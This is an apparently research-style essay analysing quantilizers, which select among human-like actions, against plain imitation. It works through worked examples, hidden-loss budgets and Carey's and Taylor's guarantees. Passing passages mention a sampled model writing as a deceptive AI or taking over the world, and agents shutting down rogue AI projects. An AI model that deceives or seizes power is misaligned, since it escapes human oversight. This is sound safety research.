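Adam Jermyn reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, posted on LessWrong in July 2022. A generative model learns to produce new examples of the kind it was trained on, such as human writing. Jermyn considers building a quantilizer by asking such a model how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. He claims that this quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

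A single sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare among human actions. Taking the best of many samples makes rare answers more common. The model may then write as an exceptionally able biologist on the best day of their life, whose invention might have harmful side effects, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. Jermyn sees a danger both in the formal guarantee weakening as the chosen answers become less typical and in the imitated agents becoming more capable of doing harm.

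Asking for a better answer has a similar effect to sampling more answers. Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a system like GPT-3 can be modelled as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. That probability is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. This point seems strongest for prompts that request unusual ability. A prompt that only describes the charity's situation helps to specify D and need not count as selection.

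Jermyn also doubts that the method is worth the sampling it requires. Selecting the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples and supplies only about ten bits of optimisation, and he expects developers to get more from larger models and longer training. One commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the biology it produces gradually improves. Jermyn replied that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. Three rounds of keeping the top tenth can make an action a thousand times as likely as it was at the start, which supports his caution.

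However, his slogan leaves out how fast power and possible harm each rise as q falls. The break-even condition includes both rates. They can differ, and in the charity's case the 0.5-quantilizer gained more than it risked.

Another commenter objected to the comparison itself, arguing that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This is a fair reply if the designer's alternative is an agent that maximises U over every available action, since such an agent has no bound on its cost. But a designer who could deploy the imitator instead still has to show that the gain exceeds k(1/q − 1).

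The same commenter expected flaws in the training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off. If the model's ordinary outputs are unsafe, k is large before any selection, and imitation fully reproduces the problem.

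## When an action is common and good enough to justify quantilizing

Carey writes in a forum post that quantilizing is best if there is a "sweet-spot" of actions that people take fairly often and that do substantially better than imitation, and that otherwise the designer should imitate. He puts no numbers on "often" or "substantially", but we can work them out from the guarantees he proves in his paper.

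### Two kinds of action

Suppose a courier firm has one unusual round of deliveries to plan. Its system can copy an experienced driver or select among the plans she might make. U is the number of minutes a plan saves compared with a standard timetable. Most of her plans save m minutes, but a fraction p of the time she thinks of a better order of stops and saves m + Δ. No plan has positive hidden value, and the average hidden loss of her plans is at most k, also in minutes.

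Imitation finds a better plan with probability p, so its guarantee is m + pΔ − k. A quantilizer with q = p uses only the better plans, so its guarantee is m + Δ − k/p. The two are easier to compare in this form:

imitation: m + (pΔ − k)

quantilizer: m + (pΔ − k)/p

The same quantity, pΔ − k, appears in both lines, and quantilizing multiplies it by 1/p. Quantilizing therefore has the better guarantee exactly when pΔ exceeds k. If pΔ is less than k, quantilizing makes a poor guarantee worse.

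Suppose k is 1 minute. If the driver finds a better plan 30% of the time and it saves 10 extra minutes, pΔ is 3, and the quantilizer guarantees m + 6.67 while imitation guarantees m + 2. If the better plan saves 50 extra minutes but she finds it only 1% of the time, pΔ is 0.5, and the quantilizer guarantees m − 50 while imitation guarantees m − 0.5. At that frequency, the plan would have to save more than 100 extra minutes on the timetable for the quantilizer to give the better guarantee.

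In the worst case, all of the driver's hidden loss falls on her better plans. If those plans make up 30% of what she does, an average loss of 1 minute becomes 3.3 minutes per better plan, which leaves most of the 10-minute gain. If they make up only 1%, the loss becomes 100 minutes per better plan.

The condition also explains the earlier example with a letter and a dinner. The fundraiser held the dinner a tenth of the time, and the dinner raised 10 more than the letter, so pΔ was 1. Always holding the dinner therefore had the worse guarantee when k was 2 and the better one when k was 0.5.

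With only two levels of score, the firm should either select exactly the better plans (q = p) or not select at all (q = 1). For any q between p and 1, the guarantee is m + (pΔ − k)/q, which moves steadily from one extreme to the other, so an intermediate q is never better than both extremes. A q below p adds risk without adding any U. The firm doesn't need a precise estimate of k to choose between the two options; in the 30% case, the answer is the same for every k below 3.

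### Where to put the threshold

Scores usually vary more than this. Let u(p) be the score at rank p from the top, where p now stands for any rank, so that only a tenth of the person's actions score above u(0.1). The guarantee of a q-quantilizer is then

(the integral of u(p) from 0 to q, minus k) / q.

This is an average with a fixed charge taken out of it. The actions that the quantilizer keeps share the charge k between them, so keeping more of them dilutes it, but each further action is a little worse than the last. Adding a thin slice of actions raises the guarantee if their score is above the current guarantee and lowers it if their score is below, in the same way that a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is higher than the average. The designer should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the score at the threshold, u(q), equals the guarantee. Setting the two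 equal and rearranging gives the rule for the best q:

the integral from 0 to q of (u(p) − u(q)) = k.

The left-hand side is the area between the curve of scores and a horizontal line drawn at the threshold. It is zero when q is near 0, at least for scores with an upper limit, and it never shrinks as q grows. The best q is where the area reaches k. (If scores come in steps, the area may jump past k, and the best q is then at the jump.)

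Sometimes the area is still below k at q = 1, where it equals the person's average U minus the lowest U of anything she does. So imitation has the best guarantee exactly when her average U exceeds her lowest U by no more than k.

For the charity's four plans, the area is 1.5 just below q = 0.5, where the threshold is the sponsored walk's 24, and 3.5 just above it, where the threshold is the letter's 20. The budget of 2 lies between these two areas, so the best q is 0.5, with a guarantee of 23. Imitation would be best only if the budget k were at least 3.5.

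If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then u(p) = 1 − p, the area is a triangle of size q²/2, and the best q is √(2k). With k = 0.02, the designer should select the top fifth. Those actions average 0.9 and the possible hidden loss is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for imitation. The best q rises with k and reaches 1 at k = 0.5. At or above that value of k, imitation is best, although its guarantee is zero or less.

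Because q grows with the square root of k, a designer who overestimates k fourfold only doubles q. Underestimating k is worse. If the true k is 0.1 rather than 0.02, a fivefold error, the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the same as imitation. If k is higher still, it guarantees less than imitation.

The threshold in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also depends on a square root, in this case of the share of corrupt states. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the paper's agent keeps the top 3.2% of states and falls short of the maximum reward of 1 by at most about 0.06. Putting k = 0.001 into √(2k) gives the top 4.5% and a shortfall of at most 0.045. The results differ because the paper's proof assumes no sound state yields more than the threshold reward. When rewards are evenly spread, the states above the threshold have an average reward halfway between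 the threshold and 1, so a slightly lower threshold is better.

### What "usually" can mean

The table below uses a bell curve to show how much the answer depends on k. It sets the person's average U at 0 and measures everything in standard deviations of U.

| k | Best q | Guarantee at the best q | Guarantee of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.94 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
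| 0.5 | 0.57 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −1.99 | −2.00 |

On a bell curve, very light selection always beats exact imitation (q = 1), so the claim that imitation is usually better makes more sense as a claim that a designer loses little by not selecting. If k is one standard deviation of U, copying gives up about 0.1 standard deviations. If k is a tenth of that, copying gives up a whole standard deviation, which is a large loss to accept for simplicity. Saying that imitation is "usually" better therefore assumes that, in the tasks people have in mind, hidden losses are large compared with the differences in U. The mathematics doesn't establish this for planning deliveries.

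When U has a long lower tail, the best policy may drop only the worst few actions. Suppose the fundraiser normally raises 20, but one time in a hundred she misses the deadline and raises nothing. With k = 2, imitation guarantees 17.8. A 0.99-quantilizer removes the missed deadline and guarantees 17.98, while making no action more than about 1% likelier. In this case the "sweet spot" includes nearly everything she does, and the quantilizer imitates her except for obvious failures.

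A long upper tail has the opposite effect. For the Pareto distribution used earlier, the best q is (k/2)³, so halving k divides the best q by eight. At k = 1, the designer should select from the top eighth, which gives a guarantee of 4, compared with 2 for imitation. At k = 0.2, the designer should select from the top thousandth, and the guarantee is 100, compared with 2.8 for imitation.

Imitation is the best choice in even fewer cases when doing nothing is also an option. Whenever imitation beats every degree of selection, its guarantee is no higher than the lowest U of anything the person does. If doing nothing is safe and has at least that U, it is at least as good as imitating. The charity raises nothing if it does nothing, while its least successful plan raises 20, so imitation is still its best choice for any k between 3.5 and 23.5.

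### Carey's four conditions

Carey's forum post lists four conditions a real task must meet before we can expect quantilizing to beat imitation. The courier's round plausibly meets all four.

Quantilizing is justified only if doing better than a person by some small factor, which Carey writes as 1/q, is enough. If U is never negative, a q-quantilizer's expected U is at most 1/q times the person's, and it is often much less. The charity's 0.1-quantilizer, for example, raised only 1.4 times as much as the fundraiser. The courier firm comes close to the maximum if m is zero, since selection raises the expected saving from 3 minutes to 10, which is probably all the firm wants. A task that needs a result no driver would reach in a thousand attempts doesn't meet this condition.

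The person must also convey everything important, either in the stated utility or in her actions. The firm may never have written down that vans should avoid the street outside a school at closing time, but the driver avoids it, which keeps k small. A common action is reassuring because people have often chosen it. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an outcome that is common only because many actions lead to it. One action leads to a sound state with a reward just under 1, while many others lead to a single corrupt state that displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that mixes random actions into its behaviour therefore spends most of its time in the corrupt state. The paper's quantilising agent samples from the two states instead, so it chooses the sound one half the time.

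Carey's next requirement is that the system should not make enormous unseen benefits rarer. A quantilizer never takes actions below its threshold, so it loses any hidden good they would have done. Taylor worried that long chains of consequences might make most ordinary actions either very good or very bad. If a person were acting, the two could cancel out, but a quantilizer might keep most of the harm without the benefit. MIRI also reports her finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The courier firm has little reason to think that the slower routes have a large hidden benefit, but a designer who suspected one would need a cap on hidden benefit as well as k.

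Finally, U must have enough slope to make departing from imitation worthwhile. The exact condition is pΔ > k for two levels of score and the area rule for any number of levels. The slope has to lie among actions that people take fairly often. If U is flat for 99% of a driver's plans and rises only in the last 1%, the rise must be very steep to meet the condition.

With p = 0.3, Δ = 10 and k = 1, the courier's round passes, and it would still pass if k were nearly three times as large. The estimate of k is the weak point. Suppose the firm counts a serious crash as a loss of a million minutes. A crash risk of one in a million per round then accounts for all of k, and the quantilizer could raise that risk to about one in 300,000. The firm needs to know the risk to within a factor of three, which is difficult from one driver's history but realistic from accident records pooled across many drivers.

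Quantilizing does not seem justified when research is judged by the number of publications. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a department that maximises this number. Its research improves at first. But time is limited, and its members soon neglect originality and significance and publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

A quantilizer would go in the same direction, but not to that extreme, because it stays within what researchers already do. Researchers under pressure do sometimes pad their lists, so the high-scoring part of D contains a good deal of hidden loss. It also leaves out some valuable work. If a researcher spends one year in twenty on a hard problem and publishes a single paper at the end, that year never appears in the top fifth by publication count. A 0.2-quantilizer would stop such work altogether, and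 any discoveries the work would have produced would be lost.

Neth's model also shows why it matters whom the system would otherwise copy. In one example, the true value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the stated measure counts only happiness. Maximising happiness drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each but a small gain for one that began with 2 of each. Imitation is attractive when the people being copied already balance what the measure counts with what it omits. A department that publishes little and discovers little, however, might gain even from maximising a crude count of publications.

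### Whether a conservative agent could do anything decisive

Carey hoped that some realistic and potentially pivotal tasks would meet his conditions, and in 2019 he thought experiments were needed to find out. Taylor had asked a similar question when she set out the theory: whether an organisation with a superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to reduce existential risk drastically, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She suggested working out which capabilities the situation would require, then checking whether a conservative agent could supply them.

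The pΔ condition does not rule this out. An action that a person would take one time in a million, but is worth ten million units more than her other actions, has a pΔ of 10. If k were 1, selecting it would be right. But k is unlikely to stay at 1 when actions have such large effects, because they can do harm on the same scale. Suppose that half of the attempts that score highly on U in fact leave the world as much worse off as the other half leave it better off. The hidden loss then cancels the gain, pΔ equals k, and selection achieves nothing. To justify selecting such actions, a designer would need evidence that people's boldest attempts do more good than harm, but there is almost no record of one-in-a-million actions.

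A milder quantilizer avoids that problem but would hardly ever take such a rare action. A conservative agent is therefore most promising for decisive tasks that capable people would already accomplish fairly often, perhaps one time in ten, but find hard to do reliably.

Taylor's paper also raises the possibility of "targeted-impact" quantilization, which MIRI describes as requiring low impact within some restricted domain but not overall. The system could then have a large effect elsewhere, and so capture more of the benefit of maximising, but its designers would have to know in advance which domain needs protection.

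## Forgone benefits and regret against the human policy

A farmer is equally likely to plant wheat or clover in a field this year. Her assistant's stated utility U is the income from this year's harvest, which is 1 for wheat and 0 for clover. U leaves out the effect on the soil. Wheat exhausts the soil, which has a hidden value of −M, and clover restores it, which has a hidden value of +M.

An assistant that imitates the farmer plants each crop half the time. The effects on the soil cancel, so its expected true value is 0.5, however large M is. A 1/2-quantilizer always plants wheat, because wheat is the higher-scoring half of her choices, and planting wheat has a true value of 1 − M. If M is 100, selection raises expected income by 0.5 and lowers expected true value from 0.5 to −99.

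The farmer's average hidden value is zero, so her policy meets the hidden-loss budget with k = 0. If there were no hidden benefits, k = 0 would make it safe to take her best-scoring action, but here it means only that hidden harms and benefits cancel out on average. The quantilizer keeps the harmful crop without the beneficial one that offset it.

Clover's hidden loss is −M, so the k/q bound, whose proof needs losses that are never negative, does not apply.

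### The bound with a cap on hidden benefit

Carey extends Taylor's bound to cases where hidden value can be positive but never exceeds a cap, c. In his proof, he measures each action a by its shortfall from the cap, c − I(a).

- No action has a hidden value above c, so the shortfall is never negative.
- The person's average hidden value is at least −k, so her average shortfall is at most c + k.
- A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as she does, so its average shortfall is at most (c + k)/q.
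- Its average hidden value is c minus its average shortfall, and is therefore at least c − (c + k)/q.

Rearranging the last expression gives the quantilizer's guarantee:

expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

For the farmer's field, k = 0, c = M and q = 1/2, so the formula gives 1 − M, which is exactly what the quantilizer gets. Carey also shows that no other policy with the same maximum increase in probability has a better guarantee. Quantilizers therefore remain the right family of policies, and the cap affects only the choice of q.

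The guarantee for imitation is still the person's average U minus k, because k already takes her benefits into account. Subtracting one guarantee from the other shows that quantilizing is better only if

gain > (k + c)(1/q − 1),

where the gain is the rise in expected U. This is the earlier break-even condition with k + c in place of k.

The change matters even in an easy case like the courier firm's. Its driver finds a better delivery plan 30% of the time (p = 0.3), the better plan saves 10 extra minutes (Δ = 10), and k is 1 minute. Without hidden benefits, quantilizing won because pΔ, which is 3, exceeded k. Now pΔ has to exceed 1 + c, so quantilizing wins only while c is below 2.

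| Cap on hidden benefit (minutes) | Guarantee of the 0.3-quantilizer | Guarantee of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m + 6.67 | m + 2 |
| 1 | m + 4.33 | m + 2 |
| 2 | m + 2 | m + 2 |
| 5 | m − 5 | m + 2 |

In the worst case at c = 2, each slower plan has a hidden benefit of 2 minutes, perhaps because it takes the driver past the depot, where she checks her tyres. These plans are 70% of what she does, so they add 1.4 to her average hidden value. That average can still be as low as −1, so the better plans, which are the other 30%, can lower it by 2.4, a hidden loss of 8 minutes each. Every plan is then worth m + 2, so it makes no difference which one the system picks.

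The rule for the best threshold changes in the same way. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.02, a designer who is sure there are no hidden benefits should select the top fifth. If hidden benefits could be as large as 0.1, the best q is √(2 × 0.12), or about 0.49, which guarantees 0.61. A designer who overlooked these benefits and kept to the top fifth would be guaranteed only 0.4, less than the 0.48 from imitation.

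A cap on every single action is crude, though, because one rare benefit can determine it. Suppose that on one round in a million a slower route takes the driver past an accident and she saves a life, which the firm values at a million minutes. The cap is then a million, and the formula gives a useless guarantee. But the rescue adds only about 1 minute to her average. If the firm knows that her hidden benefits average at most 1, then her hidden losses average at most 2, since average losses can exceed average benefits by no more than k. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 2/0.3, or 6.67, and its guarantee is at least m + 3.33, still better than imitation's m + 2. So a designer concerned about rare but enormous benefits should consider how much they add to the person's average, as well as how large they could be.

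### Without a cap or a floor, only exact imitation has a guarantee

Carey's Theorem 10 deals with hidden values that have no limit in either direction. The only remaining assumption is that the person's average hidden value is at least −k. Every policy other than the human policy D can then turn out arbitrarily badly.

To see why, take any policy S that differs from D. It must take some action more often than the person does. Probabilities add up to one, so it must also take some other action less often. Call the first a⁺ and the second a⁻. Someone who wants S to do badly can now choose the hidden values as follows, for any positive number α:

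- a⁺ has hidden value −α/D(a⁺);
- a⁻ has hidden value +α/D(a⁻);
- every other action has hidden value zero.

Under D, the first action contributes −α to the average and the second contributes +α. The average is zero, so the budget allows this choice whatever k is. Under S, the average hidden value is

−α × (S(a⁺)/D(a⁺) − S(a⁻)/D(a⁻)).

The first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1, so the bracket is positive and the result gets worse without limit as α grows. (If the person would never take a⁺, a loss on it doesn't affect her average, so no balancing benefit is needed.) Carey writes the outcome as minus infinity. Any particular α gives a finite loss, but no finite lower bound holds for every α.

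The farmer's wheat and clover are an instance of this construction, with α = M/2. Suppose her assistant copies her almost perfectly and plants wheat 51% of the time. The ratios are then 1.02 and 0.98, and the expected hidden loss is 0.02M. With M = 100, the loss is 2, compared with 100 for the 1/2-quantilizer.

The theorem does not distinguish between these two policies, because M has no limit and both losses can grow without end. Anyone with even a rough idea of how large hidden effects can be would distinguish them. The theorem also counts against changes that most people would welcome. If the charity stopped its assistant from ever inventing an emergency, the assistant would no longer follow D exactly, and the assumptions allow the invented emergency to have an enormous hidden benefit. This shows how little the assumptions contain, and I would not call it a reason to keep the invented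 emergency.

In his forum post, Carey treats this unlimited case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, since a person's actions may have consequences very far into the future. He takes some comfort that imitation keeps its guarantee even then, and suggests advancing projects that imitate human reasoning. Examples are brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, and factored cognition, which splits a problem into small pieces for people, or imitations of them, to solve. He thinks their drawback is that they could basically only make human thought faster, not better.

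### Regret is a different standard from the guarantee

Theorem 10 concerns the guarantee, but Shah's summary states the conclusion in terms of regret, which is how much less expected true value a policy yields than imitation would. He notes that the actions a quantilizer drops may have had large benefits that were not reflected in U, and concludes that only exact mimicry can limit expected regret. Both versions of the conclusion are correct when the budget limits only the net of losses and benefits, but under other conditions one can hold without the other.

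*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies planners who know the rewards but are unsure how the world will respond to their actions. In one example, the existing policy earns 2 in the first scenario and 1 in the second. The planner can replace it with an action that earns 3 and 1, or one that earns 2 and 2.

The planner who wants the highest guarantee always takes the action that earns 2 and 2, but in the first scenario this is no better than the existing policy. Tossing a coin between the two actions earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which beats the existing policy by 0.5 in both scenarios, although its guarantee is only 1.5. The best policy therefore depends on whether the planner wants the highest guaranteed earnings or the largest guaranteed improvement on the existing policy.

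A comparison of regret has to evaluate both policies in the same scenario. Petrik and colleagues criticise a common test that compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case. When uncertainty is large, the old policy can fail this test even when compared with itself.

In the farmer's field, suppose wheat does the soil no harm, so its hidden value is 0, while clover still has a hidden benefit of M. The 1/2-quantilizer plants wheat and gets a true value of 1. This does no harm in absolute terms, but imitation would have been worth 0.5 + M/2, so the quantilizer's regret is M/2 − 0.5, which is unbounded if M is unbounded.

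The absolute guarantee still holds here because the assumption limits hidden losses without offsetting them against benefits. If the person's losses average at most k, the quantilizer's average at most k/q, and any benefits can only add to its true value. Taylor's original set-up has this form. One cost she suggests is how much worse an action is than doing nothing, or zero if the action is better. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizers to a class of multi-step decision problems, also assumes an unknown cost that is never negative. Neither assumption covers benefits that the person would have produced but the quantilizer doesn't.

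| What the designer assumes about the person | Quantilizer's guarantee | Largest regret against imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden losses average at most k, and there are no hidden benefits | expected U − k/q | k(1/q − 1) − gain |
| Hidden losses average at most k, and benefits have no limit | expected U − k/q | no limit |
| Net hidden value averages at least −k, and no benefit exceeds c | expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q | (k + c)(1/q − 1) − gain |
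| Net hidden value averages at least −k, and benefits have no limit | none | no limit |

If hidden benefits are absent or capped, the largest regret equals the difference between the two guarantees, so the break-even conditions are the same under either standard.

Regret also stays finite if there is a limit on the average size of the gap between stated and true value, whether the gap is good or bad. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* considers this limit and reports that the best policy is then always a quantilizer. If the average is at most k, a very large benefit must be correspondingly rare. For any q up to 1/2, the regret is then at most k(1/q − 1) minus the gain, the same bound as without hidden benefits.

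Regret seems the better standard when a system takes over work that a person already does, since the designer could have kept the person or copied her. Imitation has zero regret by definition, even if nobody can estimate k. When a system takes on work that nobody was doing, there are no existing benefits to lose, so the absolute guarantee is the relevant standard.

Minimising regret can still involve changing the existing policy. The method of Petrik and colleagues keeps that policy where the planner's model is unreliable and improves on it elsewhere. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing treatments using records in which unrecorded factors influenced who received them. Such records can often narrow a treatment's effect only to a range. The rule with the best worst-case improvement over an existing one keeps the existing decision wherever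 this range includes zero, meaning a change could help or harm.

Theorem 10 describes a world where this is true of every departure from the human policy, so the same caution always leads to imitation. A designer could select among human-like actions in tasks where they can rule out large hidden benefits, and imitate in the rest.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor's worry about long chains of consequences is a reason to expect large hidden benefits even in ordinary work. If the fundraiser posts a letter a day late, a donor may be out when it arrives, miss a phone call and take a different job. A person cannot predict which late letters will turn out well, but a superintelligent system might.

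A quantilizer keeps the harm and loses the benefit of large hidden effects only if those effects are connected to the score U. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden value of +M and half have −M. If these values are unrelated to U, they also cancel among the actions that score best, and selection does no expected harm. When M is large, however, a very weak connection is enough to cause the problem.

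Suppose M is a thousand standard deviations of U. If U is normally distributed, selecting the top tenth of actions gains 1.75 standard deviations. If 50.1% of the selected actions are harmful, rather than 50%, the expected hidden loss is 2 standard deviations, which more than cancels the gain. An equal shift in the other direction would add 2. Without evidence about the direction, a designer who maximises expected value has no reason to avoid selection because of this possible shift, while one who wants a worst-case guarantee has an overwhelming reason.

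Better prediction could create the connection. A system can rank actions by their long chains of consequences only if it can predict those chains. If its U counts some of the consequences but not others, it might favour actions that lead to high income and great harm. This suggests that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, and that an objective limited to this year's income is less exposed to it than one that counts income over the next century.

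Counting hidden value differently doesn't remove the difficulty. In the farmer's original case, wheat does harm and clover does good. If one counts only the losses, k is M/2 and the 1/2-quantilizer's guarantee is 1 − M. If one counts the net effect, k is zero but the cap must be M, and the guarantee is again 1 − M. MIRI left to further research whether quantilizers, or some variant of them, could solve the problem.

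### Whether people would notice the missing benefits

Shah was not very worried about forgone benefits. If a quantilizer stopped producing something valuable, he expected that people could notice, turn it off and correct U to include the benefit. They couldn't do this for benefits they didn't know about, but losing those seemed acceptable to him.

This works well when the benefit is quick and visible. The charity's sponsored walk brings in new volunteers, a benefit worth 2 that U doesn't record. A 0.1-quantilizer never organises the walk. If the charity is short of volunteers a few months later, it can ask what changed and add 2 to the walk's score. The corrected score is 26, still below the dinner's 30, so the assistant may still leave out the walk, but now on the basis of a score that includes the benefit of new volunteers.

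The reply assumes that the system makes many decisions, or at least that someone can reverse the first one. Taylor's bound and Carey's extension of it concern a single choice, after which correction may be impossible. The reply also covers only missing benefits. If the farmer's wheat damages the soil and clover used to offset that damage, then after dropping clover she has to repair the field as well as correct the objective.

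A loss that is slow to show can grow large before anyone corrects it. Suppose that, compared with the farmer's own planting, selection raises the farm's income by 0.5 a year but does 3 a year of damage to the soil. If she notices after one year, she is 2.5 worse off. If yields take ten years to fall noticeably, she is 25 worse off, and in the meantime the higher income looks like evidence that the system is working.

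Some losses are hard to see whether they happen quickly or slowly. Unlike most harmful actions, a discovery that nobody made leaves nothing to investigate. If a research department selects for publication counts and its members stop working on hard problems, no one can identify the results they would have found. The department could let some members work as before and compare the two groups after several years. But this would reveal a lost benefit only if it were common enough to appear in the comparison and somebody thought to measure it, so it would miss something as rare as a one-in-a-million rescue by a delivery driver.

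Other losses cannot be undone. Suppose the farmer occasionally plants an old local variety of wheat that sells badly, which keeps its seed alive. A quantilizer that ranks crops by income stops planting it. If the modern varieties are later killed by a blight that only the old one would have resisted, adding disease resistance to U won't bring back the seed.

Whether it is acceptable to lose unknown benefits depends on what the system replaces. If it does something new, the world is no worse off without benefits it never had. If it replaces a person, others may depend on things she did that nobody listed, and preserving those things was the main reason to copy her. For a fundraising letter, Shah's answer seems good enough, because the benefits are modest and the charity can change its mind next year. For farming or research, a designer has more reason to include a substantial c in the break-even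 condition, which will often then favour imitation.

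## What must be assumed about hidden value

So far, the case for imitation has assumed that the designer knows only a limit on the average hidden value under the human policy, and perhaps a cap on hidden benefits. A designer may also know how bad any single action could be, how far U is typically wrong, or how rare its large errors are. Each of these facts changes the penalty for selecting, and some favour selecting over imitation.

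### A floor on hidden loss

Suppose no action has a hidden value below −b, perhaps because the charity's insurance covers anything worse. Suppose also that the person's average hidden value is still at least −k, that b is larger than k, and that hidden benefits have no limit.

Full maximisation now guarantees max U − b, while imitation guarantees the average U − k as before. So imitation has the better guarantee when

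max U − average U < b − k.

In the earlier example with only a letter and a dinner, the highest U is 30 and the fundraiser's average is 21, so the left-hand side is 9. With k = 2 and b = 20, the right-hand side is 18, and imitation wins by 19 to 10. With b = 5, the right-hand side is 3, and always holding the dinner wins by 25 to 19.

Quantilizing never has a better worst-case guarantee than both imitation and maximisation. All of the hidden benefit may come from an action the quantilizer no longer takes. The person's average hidden value can then stay within the budget even if every other action she takes has a hidden value of −b. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore falls to its own expected U minus b, and taking the action with the highest U would guarantee at least as much. The drop can be large, as it is for the charity's four plans. With k = 2 and b = 38.5, imitation and maximisation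 happen to tie.

| Policy | Expected U | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 27 | −11.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 33 | −5.5 |
| Maximisation | 60 | 21.5 |

The same reasoning covers every other policy S. Let λ be the smallest value of S(a)/D(a) among the actions that the person takes. Then S amounts to imitating with probability λ and otherwise following some other policy, S′, which never takes the action where the ratio is smallest. If that action has all the hidden benefit, the expected true value of S is

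λ × (average U − k) + (1 − λ) × (expected U of S′ − b).

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two guarantees, average U − k and max U − b.

Carey makes a stronger claim in Theorem 8, that for every policy, some permitted hidden-value function puts expected true value at or below both guarantees. He derives the weighted average and concludes that it "cannot be greater than either", which is wrong because an average of 10 and 19 can be greater than 10. Imitation is a counterexample to the theorem. When b = 20, Theorem 8 requires a hidden-value function that lowers imitation's expected true value to 10 or below, but Carey's Theorem 7 guarantees it 19. Replacing "either" with "the larger of the two" corrects the theorem, and his practical conclusion that one should imitate or maximise still holds.

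The result depends on hidden value being unlimited. If no action can cause a hidden loss greater than b, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q or b, whichever is smaller, so lowering q below k/b adds no risk. The best policy is either a quantilizer with q of at least k/b or full maximisation. For example, when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.02, the best quantilizer guarantees 0.80 and maximisation guarantees 1 − b, so the designer should maximise if b is below 0.2 and quantilize if it is above.

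A floor on hidden value is a strong assumption. Carey's version applies to every available action, including those no person would ever take, and his maximiser chooses among all of them. A designer who trusts the floor only for human-like actions should restrict the maximiser to those actions.

### A limit on the average error

In the second post, Taylor assumes the designer knows that U is usually close to true value. When actions come from D, the average size of the gap between them, counting both overestimates and underestimates, is at most k (E|I(a)| ≤ k).

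This restores the k/q bound whatever the sign of I. The absolute value |I| is never negative, so Taylor's original proof works for it:

expected hidden loss ≤ quantilizer's average |I| ≤ (person's average |I|)/q ≤ k/q.

In the worst case, the whole allowance k goes to losses, because a hidden benefit would use up part of k and only raise true value. The problem therefore reduces to Taylor's original one, so a quantilizer is again the best policy.

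However, k now has to be larger. In the farmer's field, hidden value averages zero but its size averages M, so the bound for a 1/2-quantilizer is 2M, twice the actual loss. A designer who knows both averages can get a tighter bound. If the size averages at most K and the net value averages at least −k, losses alone average at most (K + k)/2. For the farmer that is M/2, and dividing by q = 1/2 gives M, the exact loss.

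An average error is also easier to measure than a worst case. People can judge the true value of a sample of ordinary actions, and the designer can compare their judgements with U. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* recommends this sort of test on data held back from training, with a statistical correction for sample size. Bounds derived from theory alone can be loose. The post cites one that puts the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier at no more than about 16%, when the estimated rate is 1.8%. A ninefold overestimate of k is tolerable if scores are evenly spread, since it only triples the best q. The correction for sample size is more of a worry, because it normally needs a limit on how large a single error can be, and a sample without disasters cannot establish that limit.

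### A limit on the variance

Let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of hidden value under D. This limit is enough to bound the penalty for selecting, even if hidden benefits have no cap.

The difference between the quantilizer's average hidden value and the person's is the average, under D, of the product

(Q(a)/D(a) − 1) × (I(a) − the person's average I).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of an average product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. For the second factor that is at most σ. The first factor is 1/q − 1 for the top fraction q of actions and −1 for the rest, so its mean square is q(1/q − 1)² + (1 − q), which simplifies to 1/q − 1. Statisticians call this number the chi-squared divergence of the quantilizer from D. Compared with imitation, the quantilizer therefore loses at most

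σ√(1/q − 1)

in hidden value. The farmer's field meets this limit exactly: σ is M, q is 1/2, and the 1/2-quantilizer loses M.

Selection beats imitation if the gain in U exceeds this penalty. But the same inequality limits that gain to s√(1/q − 1), where s is the standard deviation of U under D. So a quantilizer can have the better guarantee only if s is greater than σ, meaning that the person's actions vary more in what the designer measures than they might vary in what the designer leaves out. That seems plausible for delivery times but doubtful for research judged by the number of publications.

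Having s above σ may not be enough for quantilizing to beat imitation. If U follows a bell curve, the ratio of gain to penalty is highest at q = 0.5, where the gain is 0.80s and the penalty is σ, so σ has to be below 0.80s. If σ is half of s, the best quantilizer keeps about the top quarter of actions and improves on imitation by at least 0.4s. Under a variance limit, however, quantilizers are no longer the best policies. The best policy multiplies each action's probability under imitation by a factor proportional to how far its score lies above some cut-off, while a quantilizer applies the same factor to every action that passes.

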